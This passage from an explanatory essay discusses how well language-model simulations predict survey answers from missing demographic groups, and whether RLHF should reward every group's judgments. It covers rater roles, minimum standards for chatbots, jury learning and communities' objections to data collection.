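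2. The method forms every combination of these attributes and estimates its size from public statistics. If women over 65 are 10% of a country and 30% of all adults have degrees, it estimates that women over 65 with degrees are 3%, although the true figure may be lower. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
3. A language model writes several different perspectives for each group, so that the group doesn't get a single stereotyped opinion.
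4. A language model predicts the answers from each perspective, and the method averages them within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,088 questions in 131 countries. They measured the distance between predicted and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 8 to 26% smaller than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses models trained on text from different communities. But for one of the four language models, fine-tuning on real survey answers did much better, giving a distance of 0.22 rather than 0.29.

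Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is odd when the goal is to match a whole country. Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the larger groups, which helps explain the result, so it isn't evidence that equal weights represent a population more faithfully.

The method could predict the survey answers of a group that no rater pool includes, which would help in deciding whom to recruit. But somebody would have to check whether it can also predict choices between chatbot responses. Until then, it can't replace judgments from the missing group.

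### Should a model predict every group's judgments?

Some groups' judgments are harmful, and a model that predicted them perfectly could reward a chatbot for acting on them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against matching every group. It argues that many of the preferences AI companies exclude are widespread and conflict with the companies' public commitments. The countries where surveys find majorities with such views have well over two billion adults in total, including those who disagree.

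On this view, a chatbot shouldn't endorse caste segregation or domestic violence, even where they are popular. The paper argues that developers should openly state a minimum standard based on accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law, instead of presenting it as a temporary exception to following people's preferences. Advocates of pluralism largely accept some limit. Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap also allows developers to exclude unreasonable or hateful responses.

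The best argument for including every group is legitimacy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. As representatives, they work like a small legislature whose decisions count because of who they are, even when the developer disagrees. Removing people for giving unwelcome answers destroys that authority. A company that does this while claiming a public mandate shifts responsibility for its own choices onto its raters.

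A practical reason to include them is that people often see harms to their own group that outsiders miss. A developer who excludes a group because of its views on one subject may lose its warnings about another.

A group gap means something different in each of Coyne's roles for raters. InstructGPT's labelers were there to extend OpenAI's judgment, so a model's failure to predict an absent group's preferences would not count against that aim. If raters provide evidence about what a community finds offensive, a large gap shows that the evidence is incomplete. If they represent the public, leaving a group out was unfair whether or not there is a gap, because people can have a right to vote even when their votes wouldn't change the result.

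Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve when developers separate predicting raters' judgments from deciding which judgments to reward. Coyne discusses jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts each rater's judgment and then has the developer choose whose predictions count. A developer could use a similar approach to predict every group's judgments, refuse to reward the harmful ones, and publish which groups it overruled and why. This is better than leaving a group out, because nobody can tell how often a group is overruled if the model never learned its judgments. The approach doesn't settle who should set the limits on what is rewarded. Coyne would seek binding public input on politically controversial questions, while *Position* would not let a majority vote remove the minimum standard.

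Some people may not want a model to predict their judgments. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many communities, particularly indigenous groups, object to AI developers collecting their data and opinions. A developer who respects that objection can't test the model on those communities, and should list them as untested instead of assuming the model works for them.
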